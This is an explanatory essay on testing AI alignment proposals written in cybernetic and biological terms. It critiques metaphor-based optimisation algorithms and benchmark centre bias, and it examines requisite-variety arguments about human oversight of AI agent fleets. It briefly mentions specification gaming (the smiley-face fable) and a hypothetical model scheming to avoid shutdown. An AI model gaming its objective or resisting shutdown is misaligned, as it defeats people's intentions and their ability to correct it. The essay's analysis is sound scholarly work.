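# Judging AI alignment proposals written in systems-theory and biological vocabulary

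## What these proposals say, and what it takes for one to say something

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. An alignment proposal is a method for doing this, with a reason to expect it to work. Most researchers write their proposals in machine learning terms, such as training data, reward functions and evaluations. A smaller number use terms from biology and systems theory, such as homeostasis, autopoiesis, emergence and free energy. Some of their proposals describe something an engineer could build and run to find out whether it works. Others turn out, on a second reading, to describe nothing specific. Both kinds use the same vocabulary, so a newcomer can't tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

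A proposal needs to state a method as well as a goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells a fable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which someone programs a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness. The machine chooses to measure happiness by the number of smiling faces, and fills the universe with molecular smileys. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. "Make the machine value happiness" was not a method because it left open what the machine would measure, which is where things went wrong.

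A method also needs a reason for confidence. Engineers in dangerous industries provide one in a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a standard definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". They fault one published framework for AI for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. They also point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. An early alignment proposal can't come with a full safety case, but it can at least describe what someone should do to the system and give a reason why that should produce the behaviour people want.

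### Five vocabularies

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback, in machines and organisms. The physiology article *Homeostasis* recounts that in 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow linked the self-regulation of living bodies to engineers' negative-feedback devices, and that Wiener later named the field after the Greek word for steersman. In negative feedback, a system measures how far a variable is from its target and acts to reduce the difference. This vocabulary fits some current AI practice, perhaps too easily. Developers often train a language model to score well on a second model, the reward model, which has learned to predict people's ratings of answers. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls this "second-order regulation", which renames the procedure without changing it.

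Autopoiesis is the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in 1972 with living cells in mind. A cell makes its own proteins and lipids, including those in its membrane. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) includes in its definition that the boundary is produced from within. The opposite is allopoiesis. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which produces cars but not more factories.

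Complexity science studies systems of many interacting parts. Its best-known term is emergence, which is when a whole shows behaviour not evident in its parts. Calling behaviour emergent means little without saying by what measure it appeared. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) describes any future artificial general intelligence as an autonomous complex adaptive system whose values will be emergent, and infers that nobody could foresee all its behaviour. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) bases an alignment framework on the "edge of chaos" and on autocatalytic sets, which are networks of chemical reactions that sustain themselves.

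The free energy principle comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, it holds that one can describe any system that keeps itself in existence as if it were minimising variational free energy. This quantity is an upper limit on how improbable the system's sensory inputs are under its model of the world. In active inference, the companion account of behaviour, an agent acts to bring about the inputs it predicts.

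Developmental biology studies how a fertilised egg becomes a body, and the related field of regenerative biology studies how some animals rebuild lost parts. Proposals that borrow from these fields describe cells as pursuing a goal, such as a limb of the right shape, that no single cell could represent.

These proposals are appealing because organisms regulate themselves, tolerate damage and hold very many parts to a common end, and designers would like AI systems to do the same. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) collects some striking cases. Experimenters gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, and the animals could learn from what they saw even though the nerves from those eyes ran to the spinal cord and never reached the brain directly. Newts cope with parts of the wrong size better than any machine engineers have built. Eight to ten cells normally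 form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them built the same tube, and when the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to leave the right hole in the middle.

Living things act to maintain themselves, and proposals that start from this fact reach different conclusions. Heylighen argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate because they are allopoietic, producing text for others. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) recommends giving AI systems with bodies homeostatic variables, which are internal quantities that a system keeps near target values, and expects better "user alignment" as one result. Minai holds that a generally intelligent agent must have drives rooted in self-preservation, and that complete alignment is impossible even in principle. These conclusions don't directly contradict each other,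 because they concern different kinds of machine, but each depends mostly on premises beyond the fact that living things maintain themselves.

### Inspiration, analogy and model

A borrowed term can do three different jobs, and authors often slide between them.

A biological comparison can serve as inspiration. Softmax's *scaling alignment* takes multicellular life as its pattern, describing liver cells and muscle cells as having different daily tasks but sharing the goal of the organism's flourishing. The company then runs simulations in which many agents learn by trial and error, and its first goal is to get agents to learn to align with each other in small groups. If the agents learn to do this, the result stands even if the description of cells was inaccurate, because whether an idea works doesn't depend on where it came from.

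This vocabulary can serve as an analogy, in which case part of the argument depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of such arguments. One thing resembles another in known respects and has some further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might be inhabited, since like Earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The weak point is the link between the shared features and the inferred one, since having a moon may have nothing to do with supporting life. The argument that AI agents will cooperate as cells do has the same weak point. The cells of a body nearly all carry the same genome, and a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the body's reproduction. If that is what makes cells cooperate,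 the comparison supports the conclusion only if the AI agents have something equivalent.

Finally, a borrowed term can name a part of a model with variables. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* uses the standard example of a thermostat with a set point of 22 °C in a room at 18 °C. The thermostat sends the 4 °C difference to the heater, which stops when the difference reaches zero. Here "set point" is a number, and two people would read the same value off the dial. Defining a term by a measurement, a procedure or a formula in this way is called operationalising it. The paper then extends the scheme to all organisms and lists partners, jobs and social positions among the set points of human beings. Until someone specifies what the error signal is, and in what units, when a person has the wrong job, "set point" is again only an analogy, even though the word is the same.

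The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, whose view the same encyclopedia entry reports, observed that we judge an analogy by how similar its two sides are, and a model by how well it accounts for the data. A model may start from an analogy and remain useful after the analogy is dropped. For instance, *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* models an electronic circuit on the way the body controls its temperature, but we can judge the circuit by whether it holds its temperature, regardless of how closely it resembles the body.

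The most useful tool for analysing analogies comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who adopted terms John Maynard Keynes had used in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains them by comparing gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the two share (both have mass), and the negative analogy is what they don't (billiard balls have colours). The neutral analogy is whatever we don't yet know to be shared or not, and it is the part that prompts research.

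A thermostat and a human body, for example, both sense temperature and act against deviations, so feedback belongs to the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes two differences. A person chooses the thermostat's target from outside, and a simple heating system has one device to switch on, while a body can sweat, shiver, change blood flow through the skin, or walk into the shade.

It is not settled whether the body has a stored set point for temperature. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, the physiologist Imeri (2017) describes teaching for years that a centre in the brain stores a target temperature, compares it with the measured one and directs the body's response. Imeri then came across a rival account, in which several independent loops each switch on at their own threshold and body temperature settles where their effects balance. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate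 and heat tolerance*, also uses the idea of a balance point. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* (2023) describes how the brain coordinates these responses as an unresolved question. The stored set point therefore belongs to the neutral analogy, and arguing that "the body stays safe because it has a set point, so let us give the AI one" wrongly counts it as positive. The body is not yet evidence for giving an AI a set point, though doing so might still be an excellent idea.

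### What a claim rules out

Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which one can restate as "There is no perpetual motion machine". The law tells us something about the world because it rules out such machines. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted. Popper complained that psychoanalysis could not be refuted in this way, since its defenders could fit any human behaviour into it. He also asked that people agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

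Heylighen claims that language models have no drive to preserve themselves. A model that schemed to avoid being switched off would seem to count against this claim, but Heylighen also holds that these models absorb human values from human text, and a defender could attribute the scheming to that. The claim rules something out only if someone says in advance which behaviour would reveal a drive and which would be imitation.

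Popper accepted that scientists can keep a theory after a first bad result, since the measurement may be at fault. He also thought unfalsifiable ideas could be enlightening. A claim is vacuous if it is compatible with every result anyone could observe, or if it only renames what people already knew. Such a claim may still lead to something better, but it isn't an alignment proposal yet.

Theorems need different treatment, and Popper put logic outside science. A theorem follows from its assumptions, so no experiment can refute it. For example, Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. The angles of a large triangle drawn on a globe add up to more, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because a globe is not flat. When an alignment proposal relies on a theorem, the reader should check the proof and then ask whether real AI systems meet its assumptions.

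A definition is good if different people apply it the same way and it picks out something worth talking about. It is neither true nor false, so no observation could refute Minai's definition of "bounded alignment" as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost all the humans it affects. But two auditors could disagree indefinitely about whether a system meets it until someone puts numbers on both uses of "almost" and says how to find out what people accept. Minai's further thesis, that powerful general agents can't do better than this, is a claim about those agents rather than a definition, so it needs its own support.

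### Four questions for any proposal

These distinctions lead to four tests:

- Translation test: can someone restate the proposal in ordinary technical terms, and what is new once they have?
- Exclusion test: what result would the proposal rule out?
- Baseline test: does the proposal do better than a plain method that lacks the vocabulary?
- Relevance test: does the part that someone proved or measured bear on alignment, or only on something nearby?

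Judging whether they sort proposals well requires the historical record. The easiest way to see what they require is to apply them to two invented one-sentence proposals.

The sentence "alignment emerges from recursive coherence" can be read in more than one way. It could mean that a model that repeatedly checks its answers against its earlier ones will come to do what people intend. But "coherence" could also mean agreement among several models, and nothing in the wording settles which reading is right. The first reading makes a claim, though a doubtful one, since a machine whose goal is to produce smiley faces could pursue that goal with perfect consistency. The original sentence rules out nothing, because if a system misbehaves, a defender of the sentence can always reply that the coherence was not yet recursive enough. It also offers no procedure to compare with a baseline, and no proof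 or measurement whose relevance anyone could question.

Now take "an agent with a set point for a resource stops gathering it once it has enough". Let *r* be the agent's stock and *r*\* the set point, say 100 units, and suppose that the agent uses up 2 units at each step. One translation penalises the agent at each step for any shortfall:

reward = −max(0, *r*\* − *r*)

The sentence then predicts that gathering falls to about 2 units a step once the stock reaches 100. An agent that holds 500 units and still gathers 10 a step would refute it.

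That reward equals min(*r*, *r*\*) − *r*\*, which is an ordinary reward with a ceiling, minus a constant. As long as every run lasts the same number of steps, the constant makes no difference to which behaviour is best. An engineer could have written the capped version without the concept of homeostasis, and the baseline test would end in a tie. Neither version gives the agent any reason to avoid a surplus, and if supplies are uncertain, both give it a reason to stock up. So on this reading the sentence may well be false, though it does make a claim that can be tested. A different translation, −|*r*\* − *r*|, penalises surplus as well as shortage, and an experimenter could compare it with the plain cap.

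If the two-sided agent did stop at 100, that would be relevant to one real worry about alignment, that a machine with an open-ended goal will acquire resources without limit. But we still would not know whether 100 was the right number, or what the agent would do to a person who tried to take some of its units.

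## Nature-inspired algorithms in optimisation and intrusion detection

Optimisation is the search for the best option among many, such as the shortest delivery route or the lightest bridge that will carry a given load. Optimisation researchers have borrowed ideas from biology since the 1960s, and for more than a decade some have been working out which borrowings contained anything new. Optimisation algorithms are good subjects for the translation test because one can write down the core of an algorithm in a few lines, remove the biological terms and see what is left.

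Most of these algorithms are metaheuristics. A heuristic looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one, which is often the only practical option when there are too many possibilities to check. A metaheuristic is a general method for building heuristics, so the same method can be used to plan delivery routes or design bridges.

### Three borrowings that added a mechanism

Evolutionary algorithms were the first nature-inspired algorithms. An early version, the evolution strategy, took a single solution, changed it at random and kept the better of the two. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) credits John Holland with recognising in 1975 the importance of keeping a population of solutions and of crossover, which builds a new solution from parts of old ones. For example, crossover can combine a good deck from one bridge design with good cables from another.

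Simulated annealing followed in 1983. It is named after annealing, in which metalworkers cool a metal slowly so that its atoms can settle into a low-energy arrangement. A search that accepts only improvements tends to get stuck at a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but far from the best. Simulated annealing escapes by sometimes accepting a worse solution. In the usual version, it accepts one that is worse by *d* with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on. For *d* = 1, the probability is 37% when *T* = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 when *T* = 0.1.

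Ant colony optimisation, which Marco Dorigo introduced in 1992, uses a shared memory. Suppose the task is to find a short route through 50 cities. Many simple programs, called "ants", each build a route one city at a time. Their shared memory is a set of numbers, called "pheromone", one for each road between two cities. The algorithm raises a road's number when the road appears in a short route, and in the next round the ants are more likely to choose roads with high numbers.

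A programmer can use any of these mechanisms without believing anything about metals or ants. Threshold accepting, a variant of simulated annealing from 1990, accepts any new solution unless it is worse than the current one by more than a set amount. Sörensen and colleagues take it as proof that developing a powerful method does not require a metaphor. It does prove that the metaphor can be dropped once the method exists, but it is harder to know whether anyone would have thought of accepting worse solutions without the example of cooling metal.

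Even the successful algorithms attracted exaggerated claims. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, recalls a theorem that simulated annealing will find the best solution with 100% probability under a few simple conditions. The theorem is correct, but it fails the relevance test because it assumes infinite running time, which no user has.

### More than 500 others

These successes encouraged imitation. By 2026 researchers had published over 500 metaphor-based algorithms, according to *Beyond metaphors* by Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo. Their inspirations include zombies, reincarnation, football, and Ali Baba and the forty thieves. A typical paper describes a striking behaviour, draws a loose analogy with optimisation, introduces new terms and reports that its algorithm beats old or badly tuned ones on easy problems. Sörensen compared this to an imaginary physics paper that calls quarks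 "meat" and electrons "vegetables" and presents the result as a new theory of matter.

Many of these papers cite the no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 as a reason to keep inventing methods. The theorem implies that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no existing method can be best at everything. But the theorem applies to the new method too, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, add that it doesn't hold for continuous problems, the kind these six algorithms were meant to solve.

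### The grey wolf optimiser without the wolves

Seyedali Mirjalili and colleagues published the grey wolf optimiser in 2014, and it had about 8,500 citations by June 2022. They modelled it on a wolf pack with a strict hierarchy, in which alpha, beta and delta wolves lead the hunt and the omegas follow.

In plain terms, the algorithm keeps a population of solutions, each of which is a list of numbers. At every step it finds the three best solutions in the population. Take one coordinate of an ordinary solution and call it *x*, and call the same coordinate of the three best solutions *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. The algorithm computes a point from each leader:

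*s*₁ = *b*₁ − *φ*(2*r* − 1) × |2*qb*₁ − *x*|

and likewise *s*₂ from *b*₂ and *s*₃ from *b*₃. Here *r* and *q* are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, and *φ* falls steadily from 2 to 0 over the run. The solution then moves to the average:

new *x* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3

Suppose that *x* is 4, the leaders are at 10, 8 and 6, *φ* is 1 and every *q* is 0.5. The three distances are then 6, 4 and 2. If the three values of *r* are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the three points are 10 − 3 = 7, 8 + 2 = 10 and 6 + 1 = 7. Their average is 8, so the solution moves from 4 to 8. Early in the run, when *φ* is large, the random part can move solutions far from the leaders, but later the solutions close in on them.

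Now compare particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995 with flocks of birds in mind. Each solution, or "particle", remembers the best position it has visited, *p*, and knows the best position that its neighbours have found, *l*. The 2011 standard version also computes three points and averages them:

*P* = *x* + *c*₁*u*₁(*p* − *x*)

*L* = *x* + *c*₂*u*₂(*l* − *x*)

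centre = (*x* + *P* + *L*) / 3

The *u*s are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the *c*s are constants. The algorithm then picks a random point in a sphere around the centre and adds a fraction of the particle's previous step, which keeps the particle moving.

Both algorithms pull each solution towards the average of three points that depend on good solutions. In the grey wolf optimiser, these points come from three leaders that every solution shares, while a particle in particle swarm optimisation (PSO) uses its current position, the best position it has found and the best its neighbours have found. The grey wolf optimiser also moves each solution straight to the average and has no velocity. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues find this feature, too, in earlier work, in a family of simplified particle swarms from 2008. They establish that the grey wolf optimiser is a close variant of PSO, but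 their heading, "The grey wolf optimizer is PSO", is slightly too strong because no single earlier algorithm has exactly this rule. If its inventors had described it as a particle swarm with three shared leaders and no individual memory, readers would have known at once to ask whether three shared leaders work better than individual memory.

There are reasons to expect they don't. If every solution moves toward the same three leaders, the whole population can end up in one region and miss a better one. Mirjalili and colleagues seem to have met this problem. They reported that the algorithm was prone to getting stuck, and added the random term with *φ* to fix it.

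Wolf behaviour explains very little of this. The inventors say that beta and delta wolves only occasionally join the hunt, yet their counterparts in the algorithm steer every iteration. The algorithm has counterparts for two of the seven steps the inventors list in a wolf hunt. They also say that wolves spread out to look for fitter prey, which is useful in an optimiser but is not among the seven steps.

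Translating a biological metaphor into mathematics can also save computing time. The antlion optimiser of 2015 simulates an ant's random walk, step by step, for every coordinate of every solution. The end point of a long random walk of this kind follows a bell curve, so a single random number drawn from that curve can replace the simulation. When Camacho-Villalón and colleagues make this replacement, the resulting algorithm is nearly identical to an evolution strategy from 1981.

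### Harmony search and cuckoo search

Inventors do not always accept a translation of their algorithm's vocabulary. Harmony search, introduced in 2001, takes its vocabulary from musicians improvising together. It stores a set of solutions and builds one new solution at a time. For each variable, it usually copies the value from a randomly chosen stored solution, sometimes adjusting it slightly, and otherwise picks a value at random. The new solution replaces the worst stored one if it is better.

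In 2010 Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search is a special case of an evolution strategy. Copying values from different stored solutions is recombination, adjusting them is mutation, and dropping the worst is selection. Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Salp Swarm Optimization* that, if so, harmony search can never do better than the best evolution strategy.

Zong Woo Geem, the original developer of harmony search, argued in a rebuttal that harmony search was made for discrete problems such as route planning, while evolution strategies were made for continuous ones and use standard deviations. Geem also objected that evolution strategies choose two parents for each new solution, which harmony search never does, and that Wikipedia did not list the version Weyland had in mind. Geem wrote that all metaheuristics resemble each other, much as Haydn resembles Mozart, and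 that an algorithm should survive because it performs well, whether or not it is novel.

Most of Geem's reply misses Weyland's point. The kind of problem an algorithm was first made for doesn't settle how it works, and a special case need not have every feature of the general method. The objection about parents doesn't hold either, because evolution strategies don't always use two. *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) lists "global" recombination, which draws on the whole population, among the common choices. Geem's appeal to performance is the better argument, because it moves the dispute from the translation test to the baseline test. Weyland answered that argument too, disputing Geem's published results on solving sudoku puzzles with harmony search.

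Cuckoo search, which Xin-She Yang and Suash Deb published in 2009, is named after birds that lay eggs in other birds' nests. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues first had to ask which algorithm to analyse, because the published description doesn't match the inventors' own code. In the description, each round changes one randomly chosen solution and compares the result with another randomly chosen solution. The code changes every solution and compares each result with the solution it came from. It then shifts some coordinates by a random fraction of the difference between two other solutions.

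Yang and Deb's cuckoo algorithm uses the same 1981 evolution strategy as the antlion algorithm, with a recombination step from differential evolution, a 1997 algorithm. Yang and Deb drew the size of the random changes from a Lévy distribution, which gives occasional very large jumps, but other researchers had already done this with evolutionary algorithms in 2002. Yang and Deb also said they took from cuckoos the rule that the best nests carry over to the next generation, but nothing in their account of the birds corresponds to it. The rule is natural selection, and the algorithm would not optimise anything without it.

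Authors can do this kind of work on their own algorithms. Dan Simon proposed biogeography-based optimisation in 2008, and in 2011 he and his colleagues showed that it was a generalised form of a known genetic algorithm.

### Benchmarks with the answer in the middle

Many of these algorithms are variants of older ones, yet their inventors keep reporting better results. This is partly because the new algorithms are compared with weak competitors, and partly because a popular set of test problems is flawed. On most of these problems, the best solution is the point where every coordinate is zero, in the exact centre of the search region. An algorithm that drifts towards zero, a tendency researchers call centre bias, will do very well on them even if it searches poorly otherwise.

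Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested for centre bias by running 90 algorithms on 13 standard problems, each with 30 variables, then shifting every problem by a tenth of its range and running the algorithms again. The shift moves the answer slightly but leaves the problem as hard as before, so an unbiased algorithm should do about equally well. Kůdela divided each algorithm's error on the shifted problem by its error on the original, took the geometric mean of these ratios across problems to limit the effect of any one extreme result, and counted a mean above 10 as centre bias.

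By this measure, 47 of the 90 algorithms were biased, the earliest of them from 2012. Particle swarm optimisation had a ratio of 0.97, and the grey wolf optimiser had a ratio of about 889,000. Kůdela counted any error below one hundred-millionth as one hundred-millionth, so an algorithm that reaches zero in one case and only gets close in the other has an enormous ratio. The grey wolf optimiser's ratio doesn't mean its answers are nearly a million times worse in practice, but it does make the algorithm's excellent scores on the original problems worthless as evidence.

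The likely cause is in the update rule. A particle swarm multiplies its random numbers by differences between positions, such as *l* − *x*, which don't change when every position shifts by the same amount. The grey wolf optimiser multiplies the leader's own coordinate by a random number, in the term 2*qb*₁, so its steps depend on where zero is. Suppose the best solution is at 20, and all three leaders and *x* are already there. If *q* is 0.75, the distance |2*qb*₁ − *x*| is |30 − 20| = 10, and the algorithm may move *x* well away from the best solution. If the best solution is at 0, the distance is 0 and *x* stays put. Two related algorithms fit this explanation. The whale optimiser contains the same term and has a ratio of 1,870, while the moth-flame algorithm uses a plain difference and has a ratio of 0.17. So one of the few real differences between the grey wolf optimiser and a particle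 swarm is probably a defect.

This is specification gaming with a benchmark as the objective, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Evolved systems similarly exploit flaws in their test environments. A researcher who tries many update rules and publishes the one with the best scores will tend to get a rule that exploits the benchmark.

Centre bias and empty metaphor are separate faults. Harmony search and cuckoo search are old methods under new names, but their ratios are close to 1, so they are not biased. The Runge Kutta optimiser of 2021, whose inventors complained about metaphors and promised a method based on mathematics, has a ratio of about 74,000. Mathematical vocabulary therefore needs checking too. Castelli and colleagues examined the salp swarm algorithm, which is presented as following Newton's laws of motion, and found that it computes acceleration by dividing one velocity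 by another, which gives a pure number instead of a length divided by a time squared. When they shifted a very simple two-variable problem away from zero, the algorithm did worse than random search, which tries solutions at random and keeps the best.

Random search is also the most informative baseline in the largest comparison so far. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) ran 294 implementations from public software libraries on 24 problems with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, for a total of 1,411,200 runs. On one of the problems, random search clearly beat more than 30% of the algorithms. Only about 45 algorithms ranked in the top three on any of the 96 combinations of problem and number of variables. A modern evolution strategy performed best overall.

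These results depend on the code as much as on the ideas behind it. Vermetten and colleagues used default settings throughout, and they suspect that some of the worst performers were broken implementations. The same algorithm could behave quite differently in two libraries. Cuckoo search did especially well, which is consistent with its being a renamed evolution strategy. We therefore can't tell from a good benchmark score whether a metaphor contributed anything.

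### What the field did about it

Some journals acted. The Journal of Heuristics' *Policies on Heuristic Search* allow researchers to draw inspiration from any source but require them to describe the method without metaphor, calling a solution a "solution" rather than a harmony, a bat or a country. Researchers must also break the method into components, say where each has appeared before and measure what each contributes. The journal sees little value in showing that one procedure beat another unless someone can explain why. This standard is stricter than the baseline test, which is reasonable because a flawed benchmark can easily determine which method appears better.

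In the cuckoo search article, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also propose three criteria for judging the metaphor itself: usefulness (whether it brings useful concepts), novelty (whether those concepts were new to the field at the time), and sound motivation (whether the natural process really optimises something and the algorithm represents it faithfully). Castelli and colleagues, summarising the same critique, list a fourth criterion, dispensability, which presumably asks whether the metaphor could be dropped without loss. According to the article, evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing and ant colony optimisation meet the first three criteria, and cuckoo search meets none of them. Dorigo co-wrote the article and invented ant colony optimisation, so this is partly a self-assessment, although Sörensen independently names the same three methods as real contributions. For an engineer,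 sound motivation is the least important criterion, since a mistaken picture of nature can still inspire an algorithm that works.

In 2022 several of the critics published an open letter, signed by more than 90 researchers, asking journal editors to adopt rules against papers of this kind. Kůdela lists its four complaints: useless metaphors, lack of novelty, poor experiments, and publication in journals outside the field, where reviewers may not recognise an old method. In 2026 Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reported that the number of metaphor-based algorithms had nevertheless kept growing steadily, which they attributed to pressure to publish work that looks novel. They now think people should largely stop designing metaheuristics by hand and let software assemble and tune them from known components, in some cases with language models writing new components.

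### Artificial immune systems

In one case from computer security, the biology did yield a distinct procedure. The immune system has to attack invaders without attacking the body. It does this partly by screening young T cells as they mature in an organ called the thymus. The body destroys most of the cells that bind strongly to its own molecules and releases the rest, so anything a released cell binds to is probably foreign.

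In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues turned this into the negative selection algorithm, which detects unauthorised changes to computer files:

1. Cut the protected data into strings of equal length, and call this set "self".
2. Generate a random string as a candidate detector.
3. Compare it with every string in self. Two strings match if they agree in at least *k* consecutive positions.
4. Discard the candidate if it matches anything in self, and otherwise keep it.
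5. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
6. Compare the detectors with the data from time to time, and raise an alarm if any of them matches.

The detectors are easy to describe without the biology, as a random sample of patterns that don't occur in normal data. This description also rules out alarms on unchanged data. The method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what an attack looks like, and because different computers can carry different detectors, so an attacker who evades one machine may not evade the next.

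Generating detectors can take a lot of computation. With 32-bit strings and *k* set to 8, two random strings match with a probability of about 5%. If self contains 100 random strings, about one candidate in 180 matches none of them. With 200 strings it is about one in 34,000, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the size of self. Forrest and others later found faster ways to generate detectors for this matching rule. Some changes remain undetectable however many detectors one makes, because any detector that matched them would also match something in self.

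Later versions of negative selection replaced strings with points in a space of measurements, such as the length of a network connection and the amount of data sent. Each detector became a ball covering part of the space where no normal points lie. In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues compared this version with standard statistical methods on a widely used set of simulated network traffic. One method estimates how densely normal points occur in each region and flags new points where normal ones are rare. Another, the one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the normal points. Both describe what is normal directly, while negative selection has to cover the rest of the space, which is vast when there are dozens of measurements.

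Negative selection detected too few attacks to compete with the statistical methods, though this was only one data set, and an artificial one. In a second comparison that year by Stibor and colleagues, negative selection needed examples of attacks as well as of normal behaviour to classify accurately. This undercut its main attraction, which was that it was supposed to need no examples of attacks. The one-class support vector machine needed only examples of normal behaviour.

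## Two theorems from cybernetics: requisite variety and the good regulator

Critics of the grey wolf optimiser could remove the wolf metaphor and examine the algorithm that remained. Arguments from cybernetics are harder to check this way, because the best known of them rest on theorems, and a correct theorem stays correct in any vocabulary. The weak point is usually the step from the theorem to the conclusion. Two theorems come up repeatedly in writing about AI oversight, the monitoring and correction of AI systems. Some writers take the law of requisite variety to show that people can't supervise large numbers of AI agents unaided, and the good regulator theorem to show that a supervisor must have a model of whatever it supervises.

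### Ashby's game

Ashby (1956), an English psychiatrist, explained the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* through a game between two players. D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R tries to keep the set of possible outcomes as small as possible. In Ashby's opening table, which *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* describes, R can always get the outcome *a* by picking column β if D picks row 1, column α if D picks row 2, and so on.

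That table happens to favour R. To find a general limit, Ashby assumed that all the outcomes within a column are different, so no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

Suppose a table has 12 rows, one for each disturbance, and 3 columns, one for each response. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most three of the 12 rows can produce it. R therefore can't keep the number of different outcomes below 12 / 3 = 4. *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the chapter, makes the same argument row by row. R has to change columns each time to avoid a new outcome, and eventually runs out of columns.

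For example, suppose the wind pushes a boat off course by a whole number of metres from 0 to 11, and the helmsman can push it back by 0, 4 or 8 metres. If the helmsman pushes back by 0 after a drift of 0 to 3, by 4 after a drift of 4 to 7, and by 8 after a drift of 8 to 11, the boat ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off course. No strategy leaves fewer than four possible outcomes.

Variety is Ashby's term for the number of distinguishable states, or its logarithm. With logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

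V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base 2 the boat's figures are 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which is the logarithm of 4.

Counting gives a rare storm the same weight as a daily breeze. Entropy, written H, takes account of probabilities. It measures in bits how uncertain a variable is, and is highest when all the variable's values are equally likely. With *Z* for the outcome, the law becomes

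H(*Z*) ≥ H(*D*) − H(*R*)

The proof starts from Ashby's assumption, which implies that anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance. The disturbance therefore can't contain more information than the response and the outcome together, so H(*D*) ≤ H(*R*) + H(*Z*). In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

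Some disturbances die out before anyone responds to them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, subtracts a further term, K, for this buffering. If the boat had a heavy keel, so that each neighbouring pair of wind strengths had the same effect, the helmsman would face six drifts instead of 12 and could reduce the outcomes to two. Heylighen and Joslyn warn that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

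### Does human oversight fail mathematically?

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with software tools, and some companies run them in fleets. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a scheme for governing such fleets that combines control theory, complexity science, cybernetics and operations engineering. In the cybernetic part they write that oversight must satisfy

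H(*O*) ≥ H(*A*) − H(*A* | *O*)

Here H(*A*) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating, H(*O*) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(*A* | *O*) is the uncertainty about *A* that remains once *O* is known. They add that the variety of agent behaviour multiplies as agents become more numerous and gain tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. They conclude that "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially".

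This inequality can't support the conclusion, because every possible oversight system satisfies it. The right-hand side is the information that *O* carries about *A*, which can't exceed the total information in *O*, the left-hand side. Suppose *O* is the result of a fair coin toss unrelated to the agents. Knowing the result doesn't reduce the uncertainty about *A*, so the right-hand side is 0 bits. The left-hand side is 1 bit, so the inequality still holds.

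Telukunta and colleagues go on to a second inequality, which an oversight system could fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from aids such as automated triage, summaries and escalation rules. The inequality has to hold at the busiest moment, and they want any shortfall to block deployment. They also propose the inequality as the test of whether the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is more than ceremonial.

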